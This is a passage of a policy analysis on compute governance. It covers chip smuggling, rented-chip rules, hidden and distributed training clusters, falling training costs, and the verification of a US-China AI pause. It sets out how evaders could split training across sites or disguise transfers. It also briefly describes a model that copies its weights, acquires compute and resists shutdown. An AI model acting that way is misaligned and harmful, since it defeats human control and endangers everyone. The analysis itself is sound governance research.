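A register of new chips would miss those that companies bought before it began, and old chips stay useful for years. IFP, a think tank in Washington, found that in December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented GPU clusters still relied mainly on Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, though a newer one was on sale. Five-year-old servers with the older A100 chip have tripled in price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Some buyers have also adapted gaming cards for AI work, so a register of data-centre chips alone would be incomplete.

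Smugglers can move large numbers of chips even when a government is looking for them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. Publicly alleged cases alone total almost 300,000, although courts have not yet ruled on most of them and some of the chips may never have reached China. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities detect.

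Later evidence also points to a large trade. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that China had received more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to between 1.5 and 2.1 million chips, depending on the chip model. This assumes that the 1.5 gigawatts covers only the chips. If it also includes cooling and other equipment, the number of chips would be lower.

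Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket" and says recent court cases involved less than half of one percent of its controlled products. But court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators have found and prosecutors can prove, so they are a poor guide to how much occurs.

Even the seller can struggle to account for the chips it has sold. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the rest after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Even if every chip was where it should have been, Nvidia needed more than one search to confirm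 this for a single customer.

AI chips are harder to track now that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand are among the largest importers of American ones, because more governments would have to help. Some have begun to. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Power use is a good check on import records. In one alleged smuggling case, a firm in Bangkok reportedly received servers that would have needed over 100 megawatts, when all of Thailand's data centres together have only a few hundred.

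Governments may also hide their own chips. Barnett points out that armies may keep large numbers of them in secret data centres and refuse to let anyone count them, and that a state expecting a worldwide ban might stockpile chips before it began. Satellites could reveal a new building with a large power supply on a military base, but not whether the racks inside hold AI chips or ordinary servers. A state with no hidden chips would therefore have trouble convincing its rivals that it had none without letting them inside its bases.

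The Chinese authorities may know where to find many of the chips smuggled into the country, since selling them there is legal. If China wanted to join an agreement to restrain AI, it could probably locate much of this hardware itself. Smuggling is therefore a much bigger obstacle to American control of Chinese AI than to an agreement that both countries want to keep.

### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

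A company can train a model on chips it rents abroad over the internet, without owning chips or bringing them into its country. Grunewald estimates that rented and smuggled chips together probably provide almost half of the AI compute available to Chinese companies. Companies generally treated renting as legal if neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company was headquartered in China.

The US government restricted this in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. These are companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo,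 such as China. The bureau, part of the US Department of Commerce, will decide on each application individually, so the rule is not a complete ban.

The rule also covers chips already in place. An operator needs a licence to start renting them to such companies, and operators that were already doing so have 90 days to get one. Sellers must investigate who owns and controls their customers. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, because the bureau thinks chips are more likely to be diverted from those countries. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt from this requirement if the necessary reports are filed.

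"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed used in export law, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This is the capacity of roughly 750 H100s. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share resources or workloads, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading one customer's work across several data centres.

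The rule would be hard to evade on a large scale without help from a data centre. But a seller needs a licence only if it knows about the restricted use, and a company that hides its owners well might pass the checks. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. The same chips could run a recommender system during the day and train a language model at night, so somebody would have to check what the chips were running.

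American policy has also changed direction several times, which makes it harder for companies and other governments to rely on. In January 2026 the government eased restrictions on selling chips such as the H200 to China, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China under the new policy by November. The November rule also formally cancelled a wider set of Biden-era export limits that the government had never enforced.

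All these controls are meant to keep certain countries from getting advanced AI, and they do not limit what American companies may build. They could still help with a later agreement to restrain AI development, because they require sellers and data centres to keep records of who uses the chips.

### What a hidden cluster could do

The danger from missing chips depends on how many of them one group can use together. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a well-run project might get 40% of that speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could therefore perform

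1,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

in ninety days. A training run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, roughly what outside researchers have estimated for xAI's Grok 4 of 2025, is about 160 times larger. It would need about 160,000 H100s for the same ninety days, or the 1,000 hidden chips for 40 years.

A thousand chips could still perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations in less than ten months. Al Ramiah and colleagues give that level as an example of a first threshold for closer scrutiny. In about 19 months, the chips could perform roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the amount researchers estimate was used to train GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023. With better training methods, the same chips could produce a more capable model than GPT-4, though probably not one close to the best models of late 2026.

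The cluster would be more dangerous if its owners already had the weights of a frontier model. A model with one terabyte of weights would fit in the memory of 16 H100s, so 1,000 chips could run about 60 copies, and each copy could serve many users or agents at once. The owners could also train the model further for a particular purpose, which usually takes far less compute than training it from scratch.

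A cluster of 1,000 H100s is much easier to hide than one of 160,000. The smaller cluster would consist of 125 servers with eight chips each. It would fit in one large room and, with cooling, use about as much electricity as a thousand American homes. The larger one would need more than 200 megawatts, as much as a city. Its owners would have to arrange a power supply, and its heat would be hard to conceal. For now, inspectors looking for frontier-scale training at a single site could probably ignore rooms of a thousand chips.

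However, 160,000 chips are a small part of the world's stock. If 660,000 H100-equivalents were 3% of it at the end of 2025, the total was about 22 million. Inspectors who found 99% of those would still miss 220,000, enough for the larger training run. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range for the number smuggled into China is more than enough. These chips belong to many different owners, and most are probably running products rather than available for a secret project. Whether somebody could combine them without moving them into one building depends on how well distributed training works.

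### Training at separate sites

In ordinary training, each chip works on part of the data, and the chips combine their results after every step, often every few seconds. This requires very fast connections, which is why companies put so many chips in one place. Distributed training lets separate clusters work mostly on their own. Each cluster trains its own copy of the model on different data for hundreds of steps. The clusters then send one another the total change in their weights, combine the changes into a new shared model, and start again.

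When clusters train a model together over an ordinary connection, their chips are idle for much less time if the clusters exchange updates infrequently. Suppose the model has 70 billion weights of two bytes each. One update is then 140 gigabytes, which takes about 19 minutes to send at one gigabit a second. If a training step takes ten seconds and the clusters exchange updates after every step, the chips are idle 99% of the time. If they exchange updates every 500 steps, the chips are idle only about 18% of the time. Compressing the updates can reduce the idle time further.

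Google DeepMind researchers published a well-known version of this method, DiLoCo, in 2023. In tests on small language models, eight groups of chips did about as well as an ordinary cluster while communicating 500 times less often. Decoupled DiLoCo, which the company published in April 2026, also lets the other clusters keep training when one fails or falls behind. Google used it to train a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States, over connections of two to five gigabits a second. The model scored almost as well as one trained in the usual way.

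Other groups have trained models over the public internet. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion weights, on one trillion tokens (short pieces of text) using up to 112 H100 chips on three continents. Communication took up about 17% of the chips' time. Covenant-72B followed in March 2026, with 72 billion weights trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the run, which its developers called the largest of its kind.

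Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, by a common rule of thumb. INTELLECT-1 therefore took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and Covenant-72B about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup>, which is eight times as many but only about a thousandth of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Two runs are too few for a reliable trend, but if open runs kept growing eightfold every 16 months, they would reach that level in about four and a half years, and the frontier would have moved further ahead by then.

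Volunteers and small companies did these runs with the chips they had. A government or a large company with several sites could do much more, and Google has said that it trained its first Gemini Ultra model across multiple data centres. It used fast private connections, which would be easier to notice than ordinary internet traffic. The method also tends to work less well as the number of separate copies grows, so a training run spread over four big sites is much more plausible than one spread over hundreds of small ones. A developer would need about 215 clusters of 750 H100s, the size at which the new American rule begins to apply, to do a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in ninety days.

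### Limits on small clusters

One response, which Barnett mentions, is to limit the memory of unmonitored clusters. In the usual form of distributed training, every cluster has to store the whole model and the other numbers that training needs, which takes about 16 bytes per weight in total. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a cluster of 16 can train a model of at most about 80 billion weights this way. A model with a trillion weights would need at least 200 chips at each site. A limit of 16 chips' worth of memory would therefore rule out training very large models at unmonitored sites, even if a developer had thousands of sites.

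Developers could try to get round the memory limit by splitting one model between several clusters. The clusters would have to exchange information during every step, which is slow over ordinary connections, although better compression could make it more practical. Developers could also train a smaller model for longer. The limit would therefore make secret training slower and more expensive, but it would fail if a model of 80 billion weights could be dangerous, which becomes more likely as training methods improve.

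Governments could instead lower the number of chips that anyone may own without being monitored. This would make distributed training harder, but it would bring many more universities and small businesses under supervision. Barnett also suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. In the example with 70 billion weights, each cluster would send only about 0.18 gigabits a second on average, roughly as much as a few dozen people streaming video. Providers might notice large transfers at regular intervals, but a careful developer could spread them out or disguise them.

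Intelligence agencies might do better by watching purchases and people. A developer who wanted 215 hidden clusters would still have to obtain about 160,000 chips, pay for more than 200 megawatts of electricity, and trust everyone who installed and ran the clusters to keep quiet.

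## Why limits on training weaken over time

A limit on training compute is based on an estimate of how many operations it takes to train a dangerous model. The number needed falls every year as researchers improve training methods and data. A hidden cluster that is too small to train a dangerous model today could therefore train one later with the same chips.

Algorithmic efficiency measures this progress. If a new method reaches the same test scores with half the operations, efficiency has doubled. Hardware gets cheaper too, and the two trends together can cut costs very quickly. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, reports that training a program to sort images from a standard collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

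### How fast the requirement falls

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The estimates vary so widely partly because researchers measure different things and partly because they have little data.

The figure of 3 comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. The paper fitted a formula in which a model's error in predicting text is roughly A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>, where N is the number of weights and D is the amount of training data. It assumed that better methods act like a steady yearly increase in both N and D. Under this assumption, the compute needed for a given accuracy halves about every eight months, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only pre-training, not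 the later training that teaches models to reason.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives a central estimate that the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of about 6 each year. The paper combines 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability, C, and assumes that C = k ln F + b, where F is training compute, k is how much extra compute helps, and b rises as methods improve. It estimates k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within one generation share the same methods and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, which gives a yearly factor of e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup>, or about 6. But k is estimated from only 12 models. One Llama generation alone gives a factor of 4 and another gives 20, and the full range runs from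 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

The figure of 60 comes from Scher's *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (2025). For several levels of ability, Scher tracked the least compute that any model had used to reach that level, from 2023 to 2025. The yearly fall in that minimum ranged from a factor of 2 to almost 30,000, depending on the level. The weighted average was about 60 and the median was 16. Scher's best guess is 20, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

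A single model can distort this method. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in the data to reach one of the levels, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it with far less compute. Scher acknowledges that nobody made that much progress in a week. However, a comparison of two models from the Chinese company Alibaba also suggests a fast pace. The newer one came seven and a half months later and did better with about a tenth of the compute, equivalent to a reduction of about 40-fold a year.

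Scher measured how quickly developers match an ability that someone else has already reached. This is usually easier than advancing the frontier, because followers know that the goal is possible and can often train on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes an early case in which a distilled model kept 97% of the original's performance with 3% of the training compute. The owners of a hidden cluster would also be trying to catch up, so the higher estimates are probably more relevant to them. But they would need access to a stronger model to distil it, and its developer could restrict that access.

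The higher estimates may also be inflated. Developers increasingly tune their models to do well on benchmarks, so a new model may match an older one's scores without matching its usefulness. Epoch AI's essay estimates a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, and says the evidence looks "pretty shoddy".

### What an old limit allows

The previous section's hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could perform about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in ninety days. A model that takes 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train today needs 167 times as many. If the number of operations required falls by a factor of g each year, the cluster could train an equally capable model after ln 167 / ln g years. The table also shows how many operations would be needed after two years of progress to match a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations today.

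| Yearly fall in compute needed (g) | Time until the hidden cluster catches up | Match for a 10<sup>24</sup> run after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 years | 2.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 3 | 4.7 years | 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 6 | 2.9 years | 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 10 | 2.2 years | 1.0 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 16 | 1.8 years | 3.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| 60 | 1.2 years | 2.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> |

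A government could respond by lowering the limit each year, but it would eventually have to monitor very small clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and leaving clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A cluster of 16 would take about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations. If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, after two years the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about 18 days.

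All these times depend on progress staying steady, which it may not. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. They compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They extended such trends to the training runs of 2023 and estimated that efficiency had improved 3,360-fold since 2012, or by a factor of about 2.1 a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain came from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

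If Gundlach and colleagues are right, hobbyists have gained much less from new methods than large companies have. But a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would get most of the benefit, because in ninety days it could do over 200 times as many operations as the 2023 runs in their calculation, which used about 10<sup>22</sup>. Their estimate also depends on a long extrapolation, because their own experiments used less than a thousandth of that compute.

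Their results also suggest that a limit on training could slow the efficiency gains that weaken it. Some of the best improvements may look unimpressive in small tests, so researchers who can't do large runs might never discover them. But Epoch AI thinks much recent progress came from better data, and researchers might be able to keep improving data without large runs. A limit would probably slow efficiency gains, but governments can't count on it to stop them.

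### Why a finished model is harder to contain

Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, a limit on training does not stop people from using it. Someone could copy a terabyte of weights over an ordinary one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours, and whoever got the copy would not need to repeat the training.

Deleting the model might not reassure anyone either. Barnett points out that during training, developers spread copies of the weights across many chips and save intermediate versions. Inspectors could watch a company wipe all of these and still not know whether an employee had taken another copy home. Tamper-proof records of every copy would help, but somebody might still work out the weights by measuring the chips' physical behaviour, such as their power use, and the company itself would be best placed to do this. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

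A model that could spread by itself would be even harder to contain. If it could obtain computing power, copy its weights to new servers and resist attempts to shut it down, people would have to find every copy while it made more. Barnett cites a RAND report that covers extreme responses, such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even these might fail, partly because some data centres are shielded against the pulses.

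Governments could still limit how widely people used a stolen or leaked model. A few chips might be enough to answer a terrorist's questions, but running a million agents at once would take a very large data centre. Controls on chips therefore remain useful against dangers that depend on scale, but are much less useful if a single copy can do catastrophic harm.

### How soon similar models become public

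Open-weight models can make the slow decline in training costs almost irrelevant. In the table, the owners of a hidden cluster wait between one and seven years before they can train today's best model. If a company publishes the weights of a similar model next spring, the owners can download it then.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models matched the best closed ones after about three months on average. Its late 2024 estimate, which used a different measure, was about a year. Chinese companies have published many of the strongest open-weight models, so the gap between the United States and China also matters. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

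Benchmark scores may understate the lag, for the same reason that they may exaggerate gains in efficiency. Estimates also usually start from the day a closed model goes on sale, though its developer may have used it internally for months before that. But even a lag of a year would leave little time to prepare for a dangerous ability, since hospitals take more than a year on average to install a software patch.

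Unlike the spread of ideas, the release of a frontier model's weights is a decision by one of a few companies. A government could forbid it, or require tests first, without monitoring home computers. But the rule would have to apply in every country with a leading developer, and a release that broke it would be almost impossible to reverse.

### Restricting research

To keep a training limit effective for long, governments would probably also have to restrict research. Barnett thinks some restrictions would be needed to hold AI back for more than a few months. They would apply to work that makes general-purpose models more capable or distributed training easier, and ideally to little else.

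A ban on research is much harder to enforce than a ban on large data centres. A new method may be a short piece of code or an idea that one researcher explains to another. More efficient training saves electricity and money, so companies have good reasons to research it even if they have no interest in superintelligence. An inspector would often struggle to tell whether an experiment was meant to make a medical model cheaper or a general model stronger.

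Barnett suggests tracking the leading researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. This could expose a large secret project, because relatively few people can advance the frontier and their colleagues might notice if several disappeared to work for a government. But researchers could move to a country that refused to take part, and a state might not let foreigners question the staff of its classified programmes. Many people would also object to a government monitoring scientists and deciding what they could study.

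The need for large experiments makes enforcement somewhat easier. A researcher who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, quoted by Epoch AI, said many ideas look good in small tests but not in large ones. A secret team without a large cluster would therefore struggle to learn which of its ideas worked.

### When AI does the research

Interviewing scientists would achieve much less if AI systems did the research, because a government that can notice fifty experts changing jobs can't easily notice fifty more copies of a model running in a data centre. This is one reason Barnett counts models that can automate AI research as dangerous in themselves.

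AI companies reported rapid progress towards this in 2026. OpenAI, for example, estimated that the share of short research tasks its agents finished unaided had doubled. The more worrying possibility, which Thorstad doubts, is a self-sustaining loop in which AI keeps improving AI without needing more people or chips.

Whether such a loop would keep going depends on what economists call the returns to research, r. Doubling total research effort multiplies efficiency by 2<sup>r</sup>. Suppose, as a simplification, that each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. If r is 0.7, an initial doubling of effort leads to 0.7 doublings of efficiency, then 0.49, then 0.34, and the process fades after efficiency has risen about fivefold. If r is 1.2, it leads to 1.2 doublings, then 1.44, then 1.73, and progress keeps accelerating.

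Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's essay argues that some are too low because they assume efficiency improves only threefold a year, but that they may also be too high because they credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. If those gains need ever more compute, clever AI researchers would soon run short of chips. The essay leans against a runaway loop but gives about a 15% chance to something like a 100,000-fold improvement in a year.

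The independent evidence from 2026 doesn't show a self-sustaining loop. Such a loop would make progress keep accelerating, and the one faster year that METR measured at Anthropic can't show that. The company's people and chips were also still contributing to its progress.

A loop might also be hard to recognise at first. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that progress almost doubled in speed around April 2024, when AI could do little research by itself, and the arrival of reasoning models probably explains much of it. In simulations with no acceleration, their method still detected one 38% of the time on average. A government that waited for clear statistical proof of a loop could lose months, but if it acted on the first sign, it would often be wrong.

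### The head start of large developers

Pilz, Heim and Brown are more hopeful about falling training costs. Better efficiency has an access effect, which lets more people train a model of a given ability, and a performance effect, which lets everyone train a better model for the same money. The largest developers benefit from the performance effect too, so they usually stay ahead and discover dangerous abilities first.

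A large developer's lead in compute gives others time to prepare. If it uses 100 times as much compute as a smaller developer and efficiency improves tenfold a year, the smaller one needs two years to match its current model. In that time, the leader can test the model, warn the government and use the model to repair software. The gap in compute may also grow, since the compute used in the largest training runs has risen about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Governments could therefore address the most severe risks for a while by supervising only a few companies.

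The leader's head start is worth less if extra ability stops mattering. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this a performance ceiling and give the example of software that reads handwritten digits, which has been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. If a model can already give a terrorist everything needed to make a virus, a better model adds little to the danger, and other developers eventually reach the same level. Defenders can then no longer count on having better AI, which is especially dangerous in areas such as biology, where attack may be easier than defence.

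Training some dangerous models might not require a large developer. Pilz, Heim and Brown note that an early version of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10<sup>20</sup> operations to train. The hidden cluster could perform that many in about four minutes. The head start would also disappear at once if a developer released a model to the public before noticing what it could do, or if someone stole the weights.

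The head start also offers little protection against loss of control. It gives other people time to prepare for the misuse of a model that the leader still controls, but if the leader's model escapes control, the catastrophe may begin before anyone else has caught up.

A strict limit on training could also shorten law-abiding developers' head start. If governments kept lowering the limit so that legal models never became more capable than today's, better methods would bring evaders closer to that level every year. At a threefold yearly improvement, the hidden cluster would reach it in less than five years, and law-abiding developers would have no stronger model to use in defence.

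## Why rival states struggle to agree and to verify

A national law can stop companies from undercutting one another, but no government has the authority to impose such a law on both the United States and China. Each would have to restrain its own developers and check that the other was doing the same. How hard this is depends partly on whether each would still want to race if it were certain the other had stopped.

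### Two kinds of race

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. In an assurance game, each state likes a joint pause best and races only because it fears the other will. A treaty therefore has to deter cheating in a prisoner's dilemma, while in an assurance game it mainly has to convince each side that the other is pausing.

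A single belief about AI can decide which strategic game the states are playing. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), uses invented payoffs in which each country values survival at 1 and sole control over what follows at another 4. If both pause or both race, each expects an equal share of control, worth 2. Racing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Two countries that pause therefore get 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 each, while a country that races while the other pauses gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

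The table shows what one country gets with these figures, and what it gets if a lone racer is as likely to cause a catastrophe as two racers are.

| One country's choice | Lone racer 20% dangerous: rival pauses | Lone racer 20% dangerous: rival races | Lone racer 40% dangerous: rival pauses | Lone racer 40% dangerous: rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Race | 3.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 |

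If a lone racer's risk is 20%, a country does better to race whatever its rival does. At 40%, it still does better to race if its rival races, but it does better to pause if its rival pauses, because winning alone is worth only 2.2. Pausing becomes the better response to a pause once the lone racer's risk passes 34%.

Even then, a country needs some confidence that its rival will pause. With the 40% figures, it should pause only if it thinks the rival is at least 67% likely to do the same. If the danger from a race is 60% regardless of how many countries take part, that threshold falls to 13%. If the danger is above 70%, a country does better to pause even if its rival won't. Good evidence about loss of control could therefore partly replace a treaty.

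But both governments would have to believe the evidence. If one thinks a lone racer faces a 40% risk and the other thinks 20%, the less worried government still gains by racing. The more worried one can foresee this, so it races too.

It is hard to tell what kind of race Washington and Beijing think they are in. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that American policymakers see "a winner-takes-all race". His colleague Scott Kennedy said the Chinese see several races and care more about using AI throughout their economy. Rendall and colleagues also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. But Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under President Biden, doubts that China is behind by choice. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy, described a suspicion in Washington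 that China's focus on applications might be cover for a secret programme "hidden in the mountains somewhere".

Such suspicion can start the race that states fear. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself threaten others, who respond in kind. Dasdan cites Robert Jervis's argument that the dilemma can persist even when every state prefers peace, because no authority can enforce their promises.

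### What inspectors might learn

Inspections could settle such doubts, but even states that want a joint pause may refuse them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that inspectors must see enough to be sure a state is complying, but what they see may also help an enemy attack it. If inspectors need to see more than the state can safely show, the two sides can't reach a deal, however much both would save by not arming.

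One case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. Saddam also had a reason to hide how little remained of his chemical and biological weapons. American investigators later concluded that he wanted Iran to believe he still had them. A state may therefore resist inspectors because it is weak, and outsiders can easily mistake its resistance for cheating.

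The best evidence of whether a data centre was training a forbidden model would be the code and data on its chips, but inspecting them could also reveal valuable training methods, military projects and security flaws. Even a list of data centres would give an enemy targets. The leading country would worry that inspectors might take its methods home, and a country that was behind might not want to show by how much.

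Counting chips exposes far fewer secrets, but it also reveals little about how the chips are used. The trade-off would be easier if inspectors could verify what kind of work a chip had done without seeing the work itself.

Intelligence gathering already affects diplomacy on AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, July 2026) reports that former officials think safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may help persuade sceptics in Washington to support talks, but it gives Chinese officials a good reason to say as little as possible.

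### How long a pause could hold

Gan asks how long two rivals could keep a pause going before monitoring became too expensive. In the model, capability rises from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes the leading country 18 months. The risk of catastrophe per month at any moment is

[h(F) + k(F) × v] × e<sup>−S</sup>

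where F is the level of capability, v is how fast it is rising and S is accumulated safety knowledge. The term h(F) is the state risk of having AI at that level in use, and k(F) × v is the step risk of building something stronger. A pause reduces v to zero but leaves the state risk. A year of ordinary safety research adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts both risks by 64%, so a pause helps most if safety research continues.

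The country behind advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader's methods. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If the leader halts and the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the follower catches up after

ln(1 + u) / δ months

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and u is how many times faster diffusion is than the follower's own research when the leader halts. For example, if u is 4 and δ is 13.4%, the follower needs 12 months. It would have covered the same distance in only six months if it had kept up its starting speed.

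In the full model, where research speeds up over time, Gan assumes that a follower six months behind also needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Gan takes both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chooses the strength of diffusion to fit them. Diffusion then closes 10.6% of the gap each month and provides 81% of the follower's early progress.

If both countries race, Gan's simulations give an 80% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers this to 29%, and a joint 12-month pause lowers it to 27%. A joint pause can last longer because the follower isn't catching up, and extending it to 24 months lowers the risk to 7%. But these figures assume that the first country to reach the highest level ends the danger from the other country's AI, perhaps by intervening. If the follower keeps developing instead, the risk is still 79% even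 with a 24-month joint pause.

A joint pause gets harder to protect over time because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. A follower that begins to cheat two years into the pause has the same capability as it did at the start but 16 times as much compute, so it catches up in less than half the time it would have needed then. This shortens the response window, which is the time the other side has to notice and respond.

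Gan then calculates how much monitoring would deter both sides from cheating. With the payoffs given earlier, a country gets 2.5 from complying, 3.2 from cheating successfully, and 1.0 if the other side catches it and goes back to racing. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught is at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. If monitors find evidence of cheating at an average rate of m times a month, their chance of finding it within w months is 1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>. To reach the 32% threshold, m must be at least 0.383/w.

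Countries will also accept monitoring only if its burden does not outweigh the benefit of a joint pause. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, and Gan assumes that monitoring at rate m lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Neither will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Cooperation is possible while the rate needed to deter cheating is below this limit.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Monitoring rate needed | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring (a race is worth 1.0) |
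|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The shortest window that both countries are willing to protect is 6.9 months, and the actual window falls below this at month 18.9. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but they would rather race than bear the burden of doing so. Small changes in the assumptions change the month 18.9 estimate a great deal.

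| Change in Gan's assumptions | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Responding to cheating takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries must do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never possible |

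Month 31.8 is also where the model stops, because by then a cheat could no longer catch up before the 36-month pause ends.

These dates are illustrations, not forecasts, because Gan chose the cost of monitoring for illustration and writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The more general result is that the same lead in capability gives less protection as chips accumulate, so a treaty that let both sides keep building data centres would need to detect cheating faster each year. Monitoring that took up to ten months to find a cheat would be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later.

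Deterrence is also a rather weak standard. At the minimum rate of monitoring, a country that cheated would succeed 68% of the time. A government that wanted a 90% chance of catching a cheater in the first month of the pause would need about 3.5 times as much monitoring as either country would pay for. Many governments would probably want that much if they thought their survival was at stake.

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses up, not the lost secrets that worry Coe and Vaynman. If each country lost secrets worth 0.3 by letting inspectors in, a fifth of its gain from cooperating, cooperation would be possible only until about month 12. A loss of more than about 0.64 would rule it out from the start. Inspectors who carried methods home would also speed up diffusion, which would shorten the leader's response window.

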